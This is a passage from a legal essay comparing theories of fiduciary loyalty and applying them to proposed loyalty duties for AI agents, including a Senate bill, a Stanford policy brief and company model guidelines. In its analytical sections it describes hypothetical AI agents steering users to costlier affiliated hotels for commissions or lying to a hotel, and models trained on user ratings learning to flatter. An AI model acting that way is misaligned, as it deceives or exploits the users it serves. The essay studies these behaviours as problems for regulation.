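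A trustee who sells a house for his beneficiaries already has a duty to take care over the price. Conaglen (2011), in *The Extent of Fiduciary Accounting and the Importance of Authorisation Mechanisms*, argues that fiduciary duties make trustees more likely to perform duties of this kind. If the trustee could buy the house himself, he would have a reason to accept a low price, and the no-conflict rule is meant to remove that temptation. A football association forbids referees to bet on their own matches for a similar reason. The ban protects good refereeing, but the duty to referee comes from the referee's contract.

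On this account, loyalty stops at prohibitions because other duties already require the fiduciary to do his job. Conaglen says that doing nothing is permissible, "at least for the purposes of fiduciary doctrine". The idle trustee's beneficiaries would sue him for neglecting the trust, without needing to call him disloyal. The lawyer can keep his money because he never had a duty to give it away, so a fiduciary rule had nothing to protect.

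This account has more difficulty with the golf invitation. According to Smith, Conaglen's 2010 book *Fiduciary Loyalty* treats a conflict as a clash between a fiduciary's own interest and one of his non-fiduciary duties, and requires him to avoid such clashes. The director wants to play golf and her job requires her to work, so she would be in breach as soon as her friend invited her, whatever she then decided. Smith adds that every fiduciary would always be in breach, because everyone has an interest in leisure. He would count something as a conflict only if it bears on how the fiduciary uses a fiduciary power, which excludes the golf game because it gives the director no stake in any decision she makes for the company.

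Conaglen's supporters could accept this narrower definition and keep his explanation. A trustee who sells to himself can accept a low price without anyone noticing, but a company can see when someone doesn't turn up for work. The prohibitions are most useful where breaches of other duties are hard to detect, so they aren't needed to protect the duty to turn up. This change makes judgement on another person's behalf part of the definition, which is where Smith's own theory starts, but it doesn't add a duty to act.

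### Which duties belong only to fiduciaries?

As Smith describes it, Conaglen's method counts as fiduciary only the duties that fiduciaries owe and other people do not. Conaglen finds two, the duties about conflicts and unauthorised profits. Smith offers his own job as a counterexample. An English court has held that a professor is not a fiduciary of his university, but McGill's rules on conflicts of interest bind Smith by contract, and they cover unauthorised profits too. So people who are not fiduciaries can owe both duties. Conaglen could answer that the law imposes these duties without agreement only on fiduciaries, whereas Smith accepted them as terms of employment. That answer would keep both duties on Conaglen's list, but it identifies fiduciary duties partly by where they come from, as Smith recommends.

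Conaglen and Smith have a similar disagreement about care. Conaglen leaves the duty of care off his list of fiduciary duties because many people owe one. Smith points out that a motorist can avoid being negligent by staying at home, and that the general duty covers injury and property damage. A trustee, by contrast, has to act and is liable for purely financial losses. These differences are real, but a valuer who agrees to value a house may also have to act and pay for his client's financial loss, without being a fiduciary. Conaglen can therefore still exclude care, though not simply because everybody owes some duty of care.

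Conaglen also argues that the duty to act in the principal's best interests combines three duties, none of which is peculiar to fiduciaries. Smith answers that if only fiduciaries owe this combination, it is peculiar to them by Conaglen's own test. This reply is weak, because a tenant who must pay rent and look after the garden does not owe a third duty made up of those two.

*Boardman v Phipps* is harder for Conaglen to explain. Mr Boardman acted honestly and the trust gained about £47,000, yet he and Tom Phipps had to give up part of their profit. Smith thinks that if the prohibitions exist only to discourage other wrongs, applying them to someone who has committed none is unjust, like punishing an innocent person to frighten others. The comparison goes too far, because Boardman broke a rule he could have obeyed by obtaining proper consent. A driver who speeds along an empty road similarly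 has to pay a fine, although the speed limit exists to prevent collisions and he hit nobody. Boardman also had to give up a gain rather than pay a penalty.

However, the driver's fine goes to the state, and Boardman's money went to John Phipps, who had lost nothing. Deterrence alone doesn't explain why the principal should get the money. A further reason might be that the reward encourages principals to watch their fiduciaries and sue. Smith argues more directly that the profit belonged to the beneficiaries because it came from acting for them.

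### Deterrence when cheating is hard to prove

Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman set out the economic case for strict rules in *The Fiduciary Relationship* (1991). Suppose an agent can secretly make $100 from his position, and there is a 25% chance that his principal will find out and prove her case. If she does, he hands over the $100. On average he repays $25 and keeps $75, so a purely selfish agent would take the money. Courts could remove this incentive by making him pay $400 whenever she proves her case, since a 25% chance of paying $400 would cancel out the $100 gain on average. Instead, Cooter and Freedman argue, the law makes disloyalty easier to prove by inferring it from appearances.

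How much this helps depends on why the chance was only 25%. Suppose half of all secret gains come to light, and a principal who has to prove dishonesty and loss wins half of those cases. Under the no-profit rule she doesn't have to prove either, so she might win 90% of those cases.

| | She must prove dishonesty and loss | She must prove only the relationship and the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he has to repay | 50% × 50% = 25% | 50% × 90% = 45% |
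| Average repayment | $25 | $45 |
| Average gain from cheating | $75 | $55 |
| Further loss, if caught, that would cancel the gain | $300 | about $122 |

Easier proof alone is not enough to deter cheating, because the agent still keeps $55 on average. But an agent who gets caught usually loses more than the profit, possibly including his job, fees and reputation. The strict rule reduces the further loss needed to make cheating pointless from $300 to about $122.

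The strict rule also gives the agent more reason to ask for permission. Conaglen notes that a fiduciary who takes an unauthorised profit ends up worse off than if he had sought informed consent. Suppose the agent could make a $100 profit but, if caught, would lose it and a further $100. Cheating is then worth $50 on average if the principal must prove dishonesty and loss, and $10 if she doesn't have to. If he asks and she agrees, he keeps the $100. Asking is therefore better for him when her chance of agreeing is above 10% under the strict rule, or above 50% if she must prove dishonesty and loss.

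Smith asks why a law that aimed only to deter would not take three times the profit, or four. In this example, four times the profit is just enough to stop a selfish agent from gaining on average. Conaglen answers that equity does not punish, and he accepts that taking away profits deters imperfectly. Smith thinks this undermines the theory, because the theory gives the prohibitions no purpose except deterrence and then rules out one of the best deterrents. But a legal system can want to discourage something without using every means available, just as it can want to deter burglary without giving every burglar a life sentence.

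Evidence that the rules deter people would be more useful than either argument, but there is little of it here. Conaglen cites *Bray v Ford* (1896), in which a solicitor sued for libel after someone accused him of profiting improperly from his position as a college governor. The case shows that one man cared about his reputation for obeying the rule, but not how many others the rule deterred.

The economic argument also depends on how hard the facts are to find. In 2005 the American trusts scholar John Langbein argued that a trustee should be allowed to defend a conflicted deal by proving that it was in the beneficiaries' best interests. If modern access to documents already let principals win 80% of the cases that came to light, the strict rule would raise the overall chance of repayment only from 40% to 45%, while burdening honest trustees just as much. Honest trustees can usually reduce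 that burden by asking for consent first, as Conaglen points out, but some beneficiaries are children and others refuse for bad reasons.

### Does deterrence give a reason to stop?

Cooter and Freedman place taking from the principal under the duty of loyalty and neglecting her affairs under the duty of care. The two wrongs may need different remedies. A trustee who saves himself $100 worth of effort might cost the trust $1,000. Even if the beneficiaries recover their loss only a quarter of the time, he pays $250 on average, which is more than the effort was worth to him. Ordinary compensation can therefore discourage neglect, but not a secret profit that costs the principal nothing, because she has no loss to recover.

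On this account, the idle trustee is careless rather than disloyal. The director who plays golf breaks her employment duties, and her company can deal with her absence without a special rule. Many economic writers treat fiduciary duties as the terms people would have chosen if they could have bargained over everything. On that view, lawyers have no duty to meet the client's demand, because no lawyer would agree to work on those terms.

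But the argument does not always favour stopping at prohibitions. If the trustee's idleness cost the trust only $300, he would pay $75 on average to save $100 of effort, so he would gain from neglect. Joshua Getzler, criticising *Mothew* in a passage that Russell (2018) reproduces, suggests that the strict procedures and remedies for disloyalty may also be useful for the duty of care. Russell also quotes Dyson Heydon, a former judge of the High Court of Australia, who thought modern standards of honesty and skill were low enough to weigh strongly against narrowing the law. Both therefore use deterrence as a reason to go further.

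If the problem is that the fiduciary knows more than the principal, an obvious remedy is to make him tell her what he knows, which goes beyond a prohibition. Licht (2017), in *Lord Eldon Redux*, traces fiduciary loyalty to this imbalance and gives more weight to full disclosure than writers who concentrate on conflicts and profits. Flannigan (2020), in *The End of Fiduciary Accountability*, defends strict supervision as a way to regulate opportunism and wants to undo many recent departures from it. A fiduciary who forgets to mention something useful is not an opportunist, so Flannigan's reason supports a narrower duty to speak than Licht's does.

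### What would a court be enforcing?

It is much easier for a judge to tell whether a trustee bought trust property than whether he was loyal enough. Sealy and Worthington doubted that courts could enforce a general positive duty to be loyal, and Edelman (2013) explains part of the difficulty in *The Role of Status in the Law of Obligations*. An obligation to be loyal, he writes, invites the question "loyalty to do what?" A trustee promises to invest money and a solicitor promises to conduct a case. Loyalty describes how they must carry out these tasks, so without a task a court has nothing to enforce.

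This is a good argument against an unlimited duty to advance the principal's interests. The client who demands his lawyer's money is asking for something outside the lawyer's task, and no court could work out how much generosity would satisfy the duty. The argument is much weaker against a duty to disclose, because a court can order a trustee to produce his accounts and easily tell whether he has done so. Similarly, deciding what would have been best for a company is hard, but judges regularly decide whether a director was honest, and Delaware's cases on good faith depend on that kind of finding.

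Worthington also objects that court control over the use of power cannot be what makes fiduciaries special, because courts also control how many other people use power over someone else's affairs. Majority shareholders must vote in good faith when they change a company's constitution, though they do not have to vote selflessly. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a contract let an employer form its own opinion on whether a dead seaman had killed himself, which affected whether his widow received a benefit. The UK Supreme Court required the employer to reach that opinion rationally and in good faith, although it was not the widow's fiduciary. The objection succeeds against anyone who treats every such control as a duty of loyalty. It does not undermine the stricter rule that a trustee may consider only his beneficiaries' interests, because the employer and the shareholders may consider their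 own.

### Public policy and undertakings

Finn gives a different reason for the prohibitions. In a passage from his 1989 paper that Worthington quotes, he wrote that a fiduciary's responsibility is "an imposed not an accepted one" and closer to tort than to contract. What the fiduciary agreed to do matters, but public policy may impose duties whether or not he agreed to them.

Smith replies that when public policy decides a case, it usually overrides justice between the two parties. If Bonnie and Clyde rob a bank and Bonnie keeps all the money, a court will not help Clyde recover his share, however unfair that is. If fiduciary duties worked this way, their content need not have anything to do with the relationship, and the law could impose them on anyone. Smith concedes that Finn may have meant only that the rules have good reasons behind them. That is surely true, but it does not help decide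 where the rules should stop.

A policy of maintaining public confidence might well justify positive duties. *What is the purpose of the ongoing use of fiduciary duties* discusses the Kay Review, a 2012 British inquiry into share markets, which recommended that everyone who handles investors' money follow standards of loyalty and prudence. Finn stops at prohibitions because he confines the fiduciary principle to people who seek an improper advantage for themselves or others. On that view the idle trustee is not disloyal, the lawyer keeps his money, and the golf invitation has nothing to do with the director's position. But these answers follow from Finn's definition, and public policy gives them no further support.

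Edelman, who later joined the High Court of Australia, bases fiduciary duties on what the person undertook, judged by how the undertaking appeared to others. A trustee may be free to make a profit or act under a conflict if he took the job on those terms. In one of his examples, a trustee may divide a fund among three people as he sees fit. After carefully considering their circumstances, he gives it all to one of them, who turns out to be a secret gambler and loses it. The payment was in nobody's interests, yet the trustee may have done nothing wrong. Edelman therefore prefers to say that a fiduciary must act in a way consistent with considering the principal's interests, and not for purposes unrelated to the duty.

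Edelman notes that his account does not require every fiduciary duty to be a prohibition, though people often group it with the reasons for stopping at prohibitions. How far loyalty extends depends on what the fiduciary undertook to do. The idle trustee breaks his undertaking if he agreed to manage the fund. The lawyer never undertook to give away his savings. The director may have promised to work on Friday afternoons, but she did not promise to avoid invitations.

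Smith objects that fiduciaries owe a largely standard set of duties, whereas undertakings can vary without limit. He compares becoming a fiduciary to getting married, which people do voluntarily although the law determines most of the consequences. Edelman replies that a person's position is part of the context. When someone agrees to act as a solicitor, the client can reasonably expect what solicitors normally do, so similar undertakings produce similar duties.

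Another of Smith's examples is more difficult for him. If a woman gives a friend a cheque to deposit and asks him to keep the money separate, he becomes a trustee. If she gives him a valuable letter to keep safe, he is only looking after her property and is not a fiduciary, although he has promised much the same thing. One could answer that the friend who deposits the cheque becomes the legal owner of the money and can spend it, while the friend with the letter only has possession. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on the power he has received as well as on his promise.

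### Acting for someone else

Smith's own theory is that a fiduciary's duties follow from acting for another person, just as parents' duties to feed and educate a child follow from being its parents. People do not usually think of those parental duties as ways to discourage bad parenting. Smith argues that a fiduciary holds his powers for the principal's sake, so he must use them in what he believes to be her best interests. He must also tell her what he has done and hand over what he receives, because the business was hers.

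The theory also explains why a principal generally has to reimburse her fiduciary's proper expenses: both the gains and the costs of her business belong to her. Deterrence does not explain this rule, because reimbursing him discourages nothing. Smith can also explain the strict treatment of conflicts without assuming that the fiduciary cheated. If a trustee sells land to a company in which he owns shares, no evidence can establish whether the shares influenced him, and he may not know himself.

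Smith argues that his opponents already accept a duty to serve someone else's interests. In *Breen*, Justices Gaudron and McHugh said that a person owes fiduciary obligations because of a prior duty of this kind, but denied that those obligations require him to act. Smith finds it odd to define a relationship by a duty and then leave that duty out of its fiduciary obligations. The position is consistent, since an association can define a referee as someone who must run the match and still have special rules for referees that contain only prohibitions. But the judges' labels are awkward, because the duty that makes someone a fiduciary does not count as a fiduciary duty. *The Dangerous Dichotomy* (2018) proposes abandoning the labels "proscriptive" and "prescriptive".

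Smith's rule about powers is closer to the proscriptive reading than it seems. It does not oblige a fiduciary to use his powers, so one who never uses them does not break it. A supporter of the proscriptive reading could therefore adopt the rule as a third prohibition, against using a power for any reason other than the principal's interests. Smith needs a separate duty of good faith to condemn a trustee who does nothing, and he thinks conscious neglect breaches that duty.

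English trust law gives him stronger support. In *Re Hay's Settlement Trusts* (1981), the court held that trustees with a power to distribute money must consider from time to time whether to use it. A trustee who never considers it breaches this duty, but one who reviews the beneficiaries' needs each year and decides to pay nobody does not, even though the beneficiaries receive nothing in either case. This is a modest positive duty, and it fits the idea of loyal judgement better than a duty to produce results.

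Smith can easily answer the client's demand, because the lawyer holds powers over the case for the client's sake but holds his own savings for himself. Whether accepting the golf invitation is disloyal depends on whether the director has a decision to make for the company. If she has none, playing makes her a bad employee but creates no conflict of interest. But if she knows that a supplier's offer expires at five o'clock and leaves without considering it, she ignores a power she holds for the company, and this would count against her under Smith's reasoning about good faith. Smith discusses only whether the invitation creates a conflict, so he does not say how much neglect makes a bad employee a disloyal director.

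Smith's theory fits uneasily with advisers who cannot make decisions for their clients, and Smith himself says only that fiduciaries "almost universally" hold legal powers. Worthington thinks that cases about solicitors' advice need only the ordinary law of negligence and the rule against self-interest. Smith's comparison with parents is another weaker point. Parents are responsible for their child's needs because they are responsible for its existence, but a solicitor did not create his client's legal problem. He is responsible for it because he agreed to be, and that agreement is the undertaking Edelman relies on. Smith accepts that people usually enter fiduciary relationships voluntarily, and denies only that their agreement shapes the duties.

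The theories also differ on what a fiduciary owes after the work has ended. English and Australian judges have disagreed over whether a lawyer who has finished a case still owes the former client loyalty, or only has to keep her secrets. Zhou (2024) argues that the end of the lawyer's contract may not by itself end every part of the fiduciary relationship. On Conaglen's view, the prohibitions exist only to protect the performance of other duties, so it is unclear what they protect once the lawyer has performed those duties. A supporter of Conaglen could reply that a lawyer who hopes to act against a client later may serve her less well now. Continuing loyalty is also hard to explain on Smith's account, since parents' duties fall away as the child grows up. Edelman's account explains it most easily, because a client may reasonably understand a lawyer to promise that he will not change sides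 afterwards.

### Loyalty as a way of thinking, and as freedom

The American law professors Stephen Galoob and Ethan Leib go further than Smith. In *Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations* (2014), they argue that a person can keep a promise by accident but cannot be loyal that way. A borrower who repays on time only because he fears the bank has still kept his promise. A loyal fiduciary must let the principal's interests shape how he deliberates. Suppose a trustee intends to steal the fund, manages it perfectly for ten years to win everyone's trust, and dies before he can take anything. On their account, he was never loyal, even though he made no unauthorised profit and the beneficiaries lost nothing.

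This matches what people ordinarily mean by loyalty, and it explains why the idle trustee is disloyal, since the beneficiaries' interests play no part in what he does. It is less helpful with the lawyer. If the client's interests must influence his deliberation, he needs a reason why they should not influence what he does with his savings, and that reason has to come from the limits of his role. The golf example shows how demanding the account could become. If the director refuses the invitation only because it is raining, the company gets a full afternoon's work, but her reason has nothing to do with the company, and it would be absurd to call that disloyal. Galoob and Leib's view is more plausible if it concerns her general approach to the job and not her reason for each decision.

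Courts also have trouble determining how people deliberate. They examine motives when they must, as the UK Supreme Court did in *Eclairs*, but usually after a fiduciary has done something suspicious. Enforcing proper deliberation in every case would depend heavily on fiduciaries' accounts of their own reasoning. Prohibitions on conflicts remove some of the most common causes of bad deliberation without requiring anyone to prove that it occurred. So one can accept Galoob and Leib's account of loyalty and still think courts should mainly enforce prohibitions.

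Evan Criddle, another American law professor, rejects deterrence as the main reason for the rules. In *Liberty in Loyalty* (2017), he draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over her, even if he treats her well. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. Criddle argues that a fiduciary's power creates a similar danger, and that the duty of loyalty protects the principal from domination. On this view, honesty and a fair price are no defence because the principal should not have to depend on the fiduciary's good nature.

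Freedom from domination supports more than prohibitions. It gives a strong reason to require disclosure and obedience to instructions, because a principal cannot control an agent if she does not know what he is doing. It also gives a reason not to require the agent to advance her interests by any means available. An agent who overrides her wishes because he knows what is good for her still dominates her, even if she gains. The lawyer who refuses to give away his own money has no unchecked power over the client, and neither does a director who answers the phone. The idle trustee is a less clear case. He is not using his power, but the beneficiaries have to wait until he chooses to use it. They depend on his will unless a court will make him act or replace him, and whether the court calls him disloyal makes little difference to their freedom.

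### Where the theories divide

The table gives each theory's answers, using the narrower definition of a conflict that Conaglen's supporters could adopt.

| Reason for loyalty | Trustee at home with the blinds drawn | "Give me all your money" | Golf invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting other duties | Breaks other duties, but is not disloyal | No duty to pay | No breach in receiving it |
| Deterring hidden cheating | Careless, unless compensation deters too little | No duty to pay, since no lawyer would agree to it | Her absence would be easy to see |
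| Public policy, as Finn uses it | Not disloyal, since he seeks no advantage | No duty to pay | Unconnected with her position |
| What the fiduciary undertook | Breaks his undertaking if he agreed to manage the fund | Never undertaken | No breach in receiving it |
| Acting for another | Disloyal if he knowingly ignores the beneficiaries | The savings are the lawyer's own | No conflict, but ignoring an urgent decision may be bad faith |
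| Shaping deliberation | Disloyal | No duty to pay, but only because his role has limits | Depends on her general approach to the job |
| Freedom from domination | Depends on whether a court can intervene | No duty to pay | No unchecked power involved |

None of these theories supports an unlimited duty to serve the principal, and a supporter of positive duties can still accept the argument from deterrence. Deterrence explains well why courts take profits from honest fiduciaries, but less well why the principal receives those profits or why she must pay her fiduciary's expenses. *What is the purpose of the ongoing use of fiduciary duties* tries to bring the approaches closer together by widening Conaglen's theory, so that the prohibitions protect the whole relationship of trust and confidence as well as the performance of particular duties.

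Even if loyalty includes both prohibitions and positive duties, there is a good reason to enforce them differently. A fiduciary can nearly always decline a profit or ask for consent, so he can comply with a prohibition even if good intentions are no defence. He cannot be as sure of doing what is best for the principal, because that depends on facts he may not know and choices about which sensible people disagree. Strict liability for getting those choices wrong would punish bad luck. A positive duty is fairer if it covers things he can control, such as honestly considering the principal's interests and telling the principal what he knows.

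## Do proposed duties for AI agents forbid disloyalty or require service?

A trustee makes his own decisions, but a company that offers an AI agent trains or configures it in advance and rarely sees the individual decisions that help or hurt a user. Lawmakers, scholars and AI companies have nevertheless begun to write loyalty rules for AI agents. Several promise an agent that acts in the user's best interests, which sounds like the prescriptive reading, but most of the detailed rules under that promise are prohibitions. The positive duties usually appear under the headings of care and disclosure.

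### Who would owe the duty

Software is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a legal duty. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, adds that software has no assets to pay a judgment. The brief would put the duty on both the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which offers it to users.

They doubt that courts would do this without a statute. In agency law the principal must be able to control the agent, but someone who uses a commercial AI agent does not control the company behind it. Priceline's customers lost their case for much the same reason. The brief therefore asks Congress for a statute modeled on ERISA, the American pensions law. Under ERISA, a person is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that he performs certain functions. Similarly, an AI company would be a fiduciary only when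 an agent under its control acts for a user with delegated authority, and only within the delegated task.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that some of these relationships are already fiduciary, for a reason close to Edelman's theory of undertakings. A company that builds an assistant for advice or companionship designs it to seem attentive and concerned, and so invites people to rely on it. In Lange's view, that design is an undertaking to act for the user, even if the terms of service deny it. English courts might disagree, because an AI company could argue that it was plainly trying to make a sale, like the car dealers in *Hopcraft*. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an assistant may spend months learning about a user's worries and a car dealer does not.

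These two proposals would protect different people. Lange's duties depend on reliance that builds up over time, so the woman who uses an agent once to book a hotel room might get no protection. The Stanford proposal could protect her because the agent acts for her, although Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance. But the proposal would not protect the user of a companion chatbot that only talks, however much that user depends on it.

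Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chose a different arrangement for a bill that would let people send AI agents to shop, post and manage accounts for them on large online platforms. The discussion draft, his office's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), puts the duties on the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a pattern of violations by the agents counts as a violation by the provider. It is unclear who would be responsible for a single disloyal booking. The definition of a provider also includes someone who runs an agent only for herself. She would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, and make sure that her software was loyal to her. Lange avoids this oddity by leaving aside models that users run on their own computers.

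The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also thinks developers who instruct agents, not the agents, would be liable for harm. He was responding to incidents of unauthorised access, not disloyal shopping, but his reasoning would apply to both.

Loyalty can also serve as a standard for how a model should behave, whatever the law requires of its maker. Mark Riedl and Deven Desai argued in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that computer scientists have thought carefully about making an agent do only what its principal wants, but have neglected loyalty and disclosure, with unintended results for shopping agents. Loyal Agents, a project of Stanford and Consumer Reports, tries to address this neglect with a contract between user, provider and agent whose terms evaluators can test. AI companies also write their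 own standards, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Users would find it hard to sue on either document, since both describe how the company wants its models to behave.

### Sorting the rules

The table sorts each text's rules by whether someone could break them by doing nothing, since their grammar is a poor guide.

| Text | Rules that only an action can break | Rules that inaction can break |
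|---|---|---|
| Warner's draft (June 2026) | No benefit to the agent at the user's expense; no foreseeable harm to her; no departure from her directions or reasonable expectations; no use of her data for advertising, profiling or sale; no handing over of authority without her specific permission | Protect her data; act with ordinary care, skill and diligence; record actions and show her the records on request |
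| Genasci Smith and colleagues (August 2026) | No steering towards the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine the user's interests; no use of data beyond the task without informed consent; no high-stakes action of certain kinds without approval | Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent |
| Lange (2026) | No letting the company's interest in engagement shape the system at users' expense; no revising the system for purposes foreign to the relationship | Look for harms that users cannot see, and respond to them; tell users material facts at the start and when things change |
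| Loyal Agents | No disloyalty; no going beyond spending limits or approved sellers | Carry out the task; take care; disclose |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (late 2025) | No pursuit of goals such as OpenAI's revenue | Help with what the user means; point out conflicts with her longer-term goals |
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | No special weight for Anthropic's interests in giving advice; no letting a business turn the model against its users | Share relevant information by default; tell users what it cannot help with |

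Every text contains some positive duty, so none of them applies the proscriptive reading to the whole relationship. But only some treat the positive duties as part of loyalty. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* lists loyalty, care, obedience, disclosure and a duty to act as separate items in the contract. An agent that ignored its user's request would breach the duty to act, but not necessarily the duty of loyalty. Australian judges would approve of this separation, and the user would lose nothing by it as long as the other duties were as easy to enforce as loyalty.

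### Warner's promise of "best interests"

Warner released the discussion draft on 29 June 2026 to get comments before formally introducing it (Senator Warner's office, 2026). He introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051 (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026), though Genasci Smith and colleagues still described it as a draft in August. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists much the same duties in the introduced version and notes that the bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

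If Congress does not pass this bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and a senator will have to reintroduce it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will have a new chance to regulate AI when they retake Congress, possibly with some Republican help, but that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

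Senator Warner has described the bill in strongly prescriptive terms. His office's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a short summary of the draft, promises agents that act with a "duty of loyalty" and in the user's best interest. The office's press release of 21 July, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), repeats the promise of best interests. Neither phrase appears in the draft's list of duties. The office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes agents that act for users "in their best interests", but then explains the duties mainly as things that agents cannot do. None of these documents explains the difference between the promise and the duties.

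The hotel example shows what is missing, assuming the woman books through a platform large enough for the bill to cover. Booking the more expensive Room B for its $30 commission would break the rule against benefiting the agent at her expense. If the two rooms cost the same, that rule would allow the commission, although the no-profit rule would not. Warner's office seems to want the looser rule, because its explanation allows affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, as long as the agent has not put its own interests ahead of the user's.

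The rule's wording also has a gap. It forbids conduct that benefits the "custodial user agent", but the commission goes to the company that provides the agent, not to the software. A court would probably read the term to include the provider, since the clause would otherwise cover almost nothing. Naming the provider in the bill would remove the doubt.

The draft deals only indirectly with whether the agent must tell the woman that her event has moved. The agent must record its own actions and show her the records if she asks, but the move was not one of its actions. The agent also may not manage her purchases in a way that will cause her foreseeable harm, so it must not book a room that she can neither use nor cancel. But it could obey that rule by stopping work without telling her why. Only the requirement of ordinary care and diligence gives it a reason to tell her. The draft therefore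 relies on the duty of care to inform her, as Lord Justice Millett's scheme in *Mothew* probably would.

The list protects only the user, so it does not directly forbid the agent from lying to the hotel to get Room A for $150. A platform may shut out an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud, which discourages repeated lying more than a single lie.

### When the user cannot consent

Warner's prohibitions are in one respect stricter than those of fiduciary law, which informed consent can lift. Under the draft, no contract or "form of user consent" can waive or limit the duties.

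This prevents companies from hiding a waiver in terms of service that nobody reads, but it also removes choices that informed adults might reasonably make. Suppose a user tells her agent to buy cigarettes. The harm is foreseeable, and the draft has no exception for harm she has knowingly accepted. The agent seems to break the rule if it buys them and fails to follow her wishes if it refuses. The FTC could solve this by writing regulations that exclude risks the user chose. Without such an exclusion, the agent least likely to break the rule would be one that does very little.

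Genasci Smith and colleagues would let a company use someone's data for advertising or to train models if she gave informed consent, whereas Warner would forbid advertising uses even with consent. Their fourth obligation would require the agent to get the user's approval before certain actions, for instance in financial services. They limit this to serious decisions because an agent that asked about everything would be of little use. But they also doubt how well disclosure works. They point out that it helps only a consumer who has the time and skill to evaluate it, and that she may never see the options an agent rejected. If disclosing a commission has these limits, asking to use her data probably does too.

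Neither approach gives a user what John Phipps received in *Boardman*. The FTC would enforce Warner's bill as a consumer protection rule and count each affected user as a separate violation in setting fines. Warner's explanation of the bill describes a complaint process but no right for users to sue. A fine might discourage a company from taking $30 commissions on a million bookings, but the money would not go to the affected users. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a private right to sue but think it would be inadequate alone, because users cannot see when an agent has steered them and would usually lose only a small amount.

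Honest mistakes raise a separate problem. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The proposed bill does not specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider should bear the extra cost. A duty of loyalty could not settle that question either if the agent misunderstood her.

### What the Stanford brief adds to its prohibitions

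Genasci Smith and colleagues define the duty of loyalty more broadly than the obligations they derive from it. Under their definition, companies must act in users' best interests within the delegated task, "free from undisclosed conflicts of interest". The brief's four obligations cover disclosure, steering, data and consent before high-stakes actions, and none would require an agent to look for the best room.

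The brief gives the example of an agent that reserves a more expensive hotel with a commercial tie to the agent's company, without telling the user about cheaper and better-reviewed alternatives. This agent both favours an affiliate and withholds the alternatives. An agent that books the first acceptable hotel it finds, with no commercial reason, may cost the user just as much, but it breaks none of the four obligations. The general phrase "best interests" might cover this conduct, and the brief says that a fiduciary framework involves "at least" these four obligations, so the list is not exhaustive. Congress would still have to decide whether to enact the phrase or only the list.

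The duty to disclose is also narrower than it looks, because it covers only referral fees, revenue-sharing and similar ties that could influence the agent. The brief partly bases it on an agent's common-law duty to disclose facts material to the relationship, which is much wider and would include the news about the woman's event. Limited to conflicts, the new duty is close to the High Court of Australia's account in *Maguire v Makaronis*, in which a fiduciary discloses so that the principal can consent. It still goes further than Warner's draft on commissions. If Rooms A and B both cost $220, the company would still have to disclose the $30.

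The ban on steering applies only if steering "materially" undermines the user's interests. Whether an extra $40 on a $220 room is material is unclear. A regulator would have to set a figure or judge each case. A company that took a few dollars from each of a million users could argue that it had materially harmed none of them, an argument that would fail under the no-profit rule.

The data rule is closer to traditional law. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare the operator of a shopping agent, who might learn commercial secrets from users' purchases, with a lawyer who trades shares on what a client has told him. The lawyer is disloyal even if the client loses nothing, and they want the same rule for the operator. They do not explain why harm should matter for steering but not for data. One possible reason is that a ban on all steering would be hard to apply because nearly every recommendation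 favours some seller, whereas a company can fairly easily limit its use of data to one purpose.

### Duties to look for harm and to speak

Lange comes closest to the prescriptive reading. The paper gives developers duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and defines loyalty partly in positive terms, as acting in the user's interests. But its example of a negative duty is loyalty's ban on acting under a conflict of interest, and its example of a positive duty is the duty to investigate, which is part of care. Here too, most of the positive obligations come from duties other than loyalty.

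Lange's account of loyalty concentrates on how companies train their models. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and people like answers that agree with them, so the model tends to flatter. Whether this is disloyal depends on what the company measures and why. Training on feedback that tracks users' benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect guide to people's interests, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It can become disloyal if the company knows the scores mislead but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Training a model to increase retention or revenue is a conflict from the start.

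Leaving the scores uncorrected resembles the knowing neglect that counts as disloyal under Delaware law. But Delaware law does not require a competing interest, whereas Lange invokes loyalty because the company's interest in engagement explains its failure to correct them.

A company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the system treats users, or by having outsiders review its training methods. If neither works, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange thinks neutralising may be especially hard for commercial assistants. A financial adviser's commission is separate from his advice, but the measure of engagement may be built into what an assistant learns to do.

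How strict this duty is remains uncertain. Lange holds that a conflict breaches loyalty even if nobody suffers harm, which matches the rule in *Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie*. Elsewhere the paper allows companies to consider commercial factors and forbids acting on them only where this "exclusively trades user interests against developer interests". Suppose a company shortens its assistant's answers, both to cut costs and to make them easier to read. The company has acted under a conflict and so breaches the strict rule, but the looser wording permits the change. Most commercial decisions have mixed motives like these, so much of the duty's effect would depend on which version applies.

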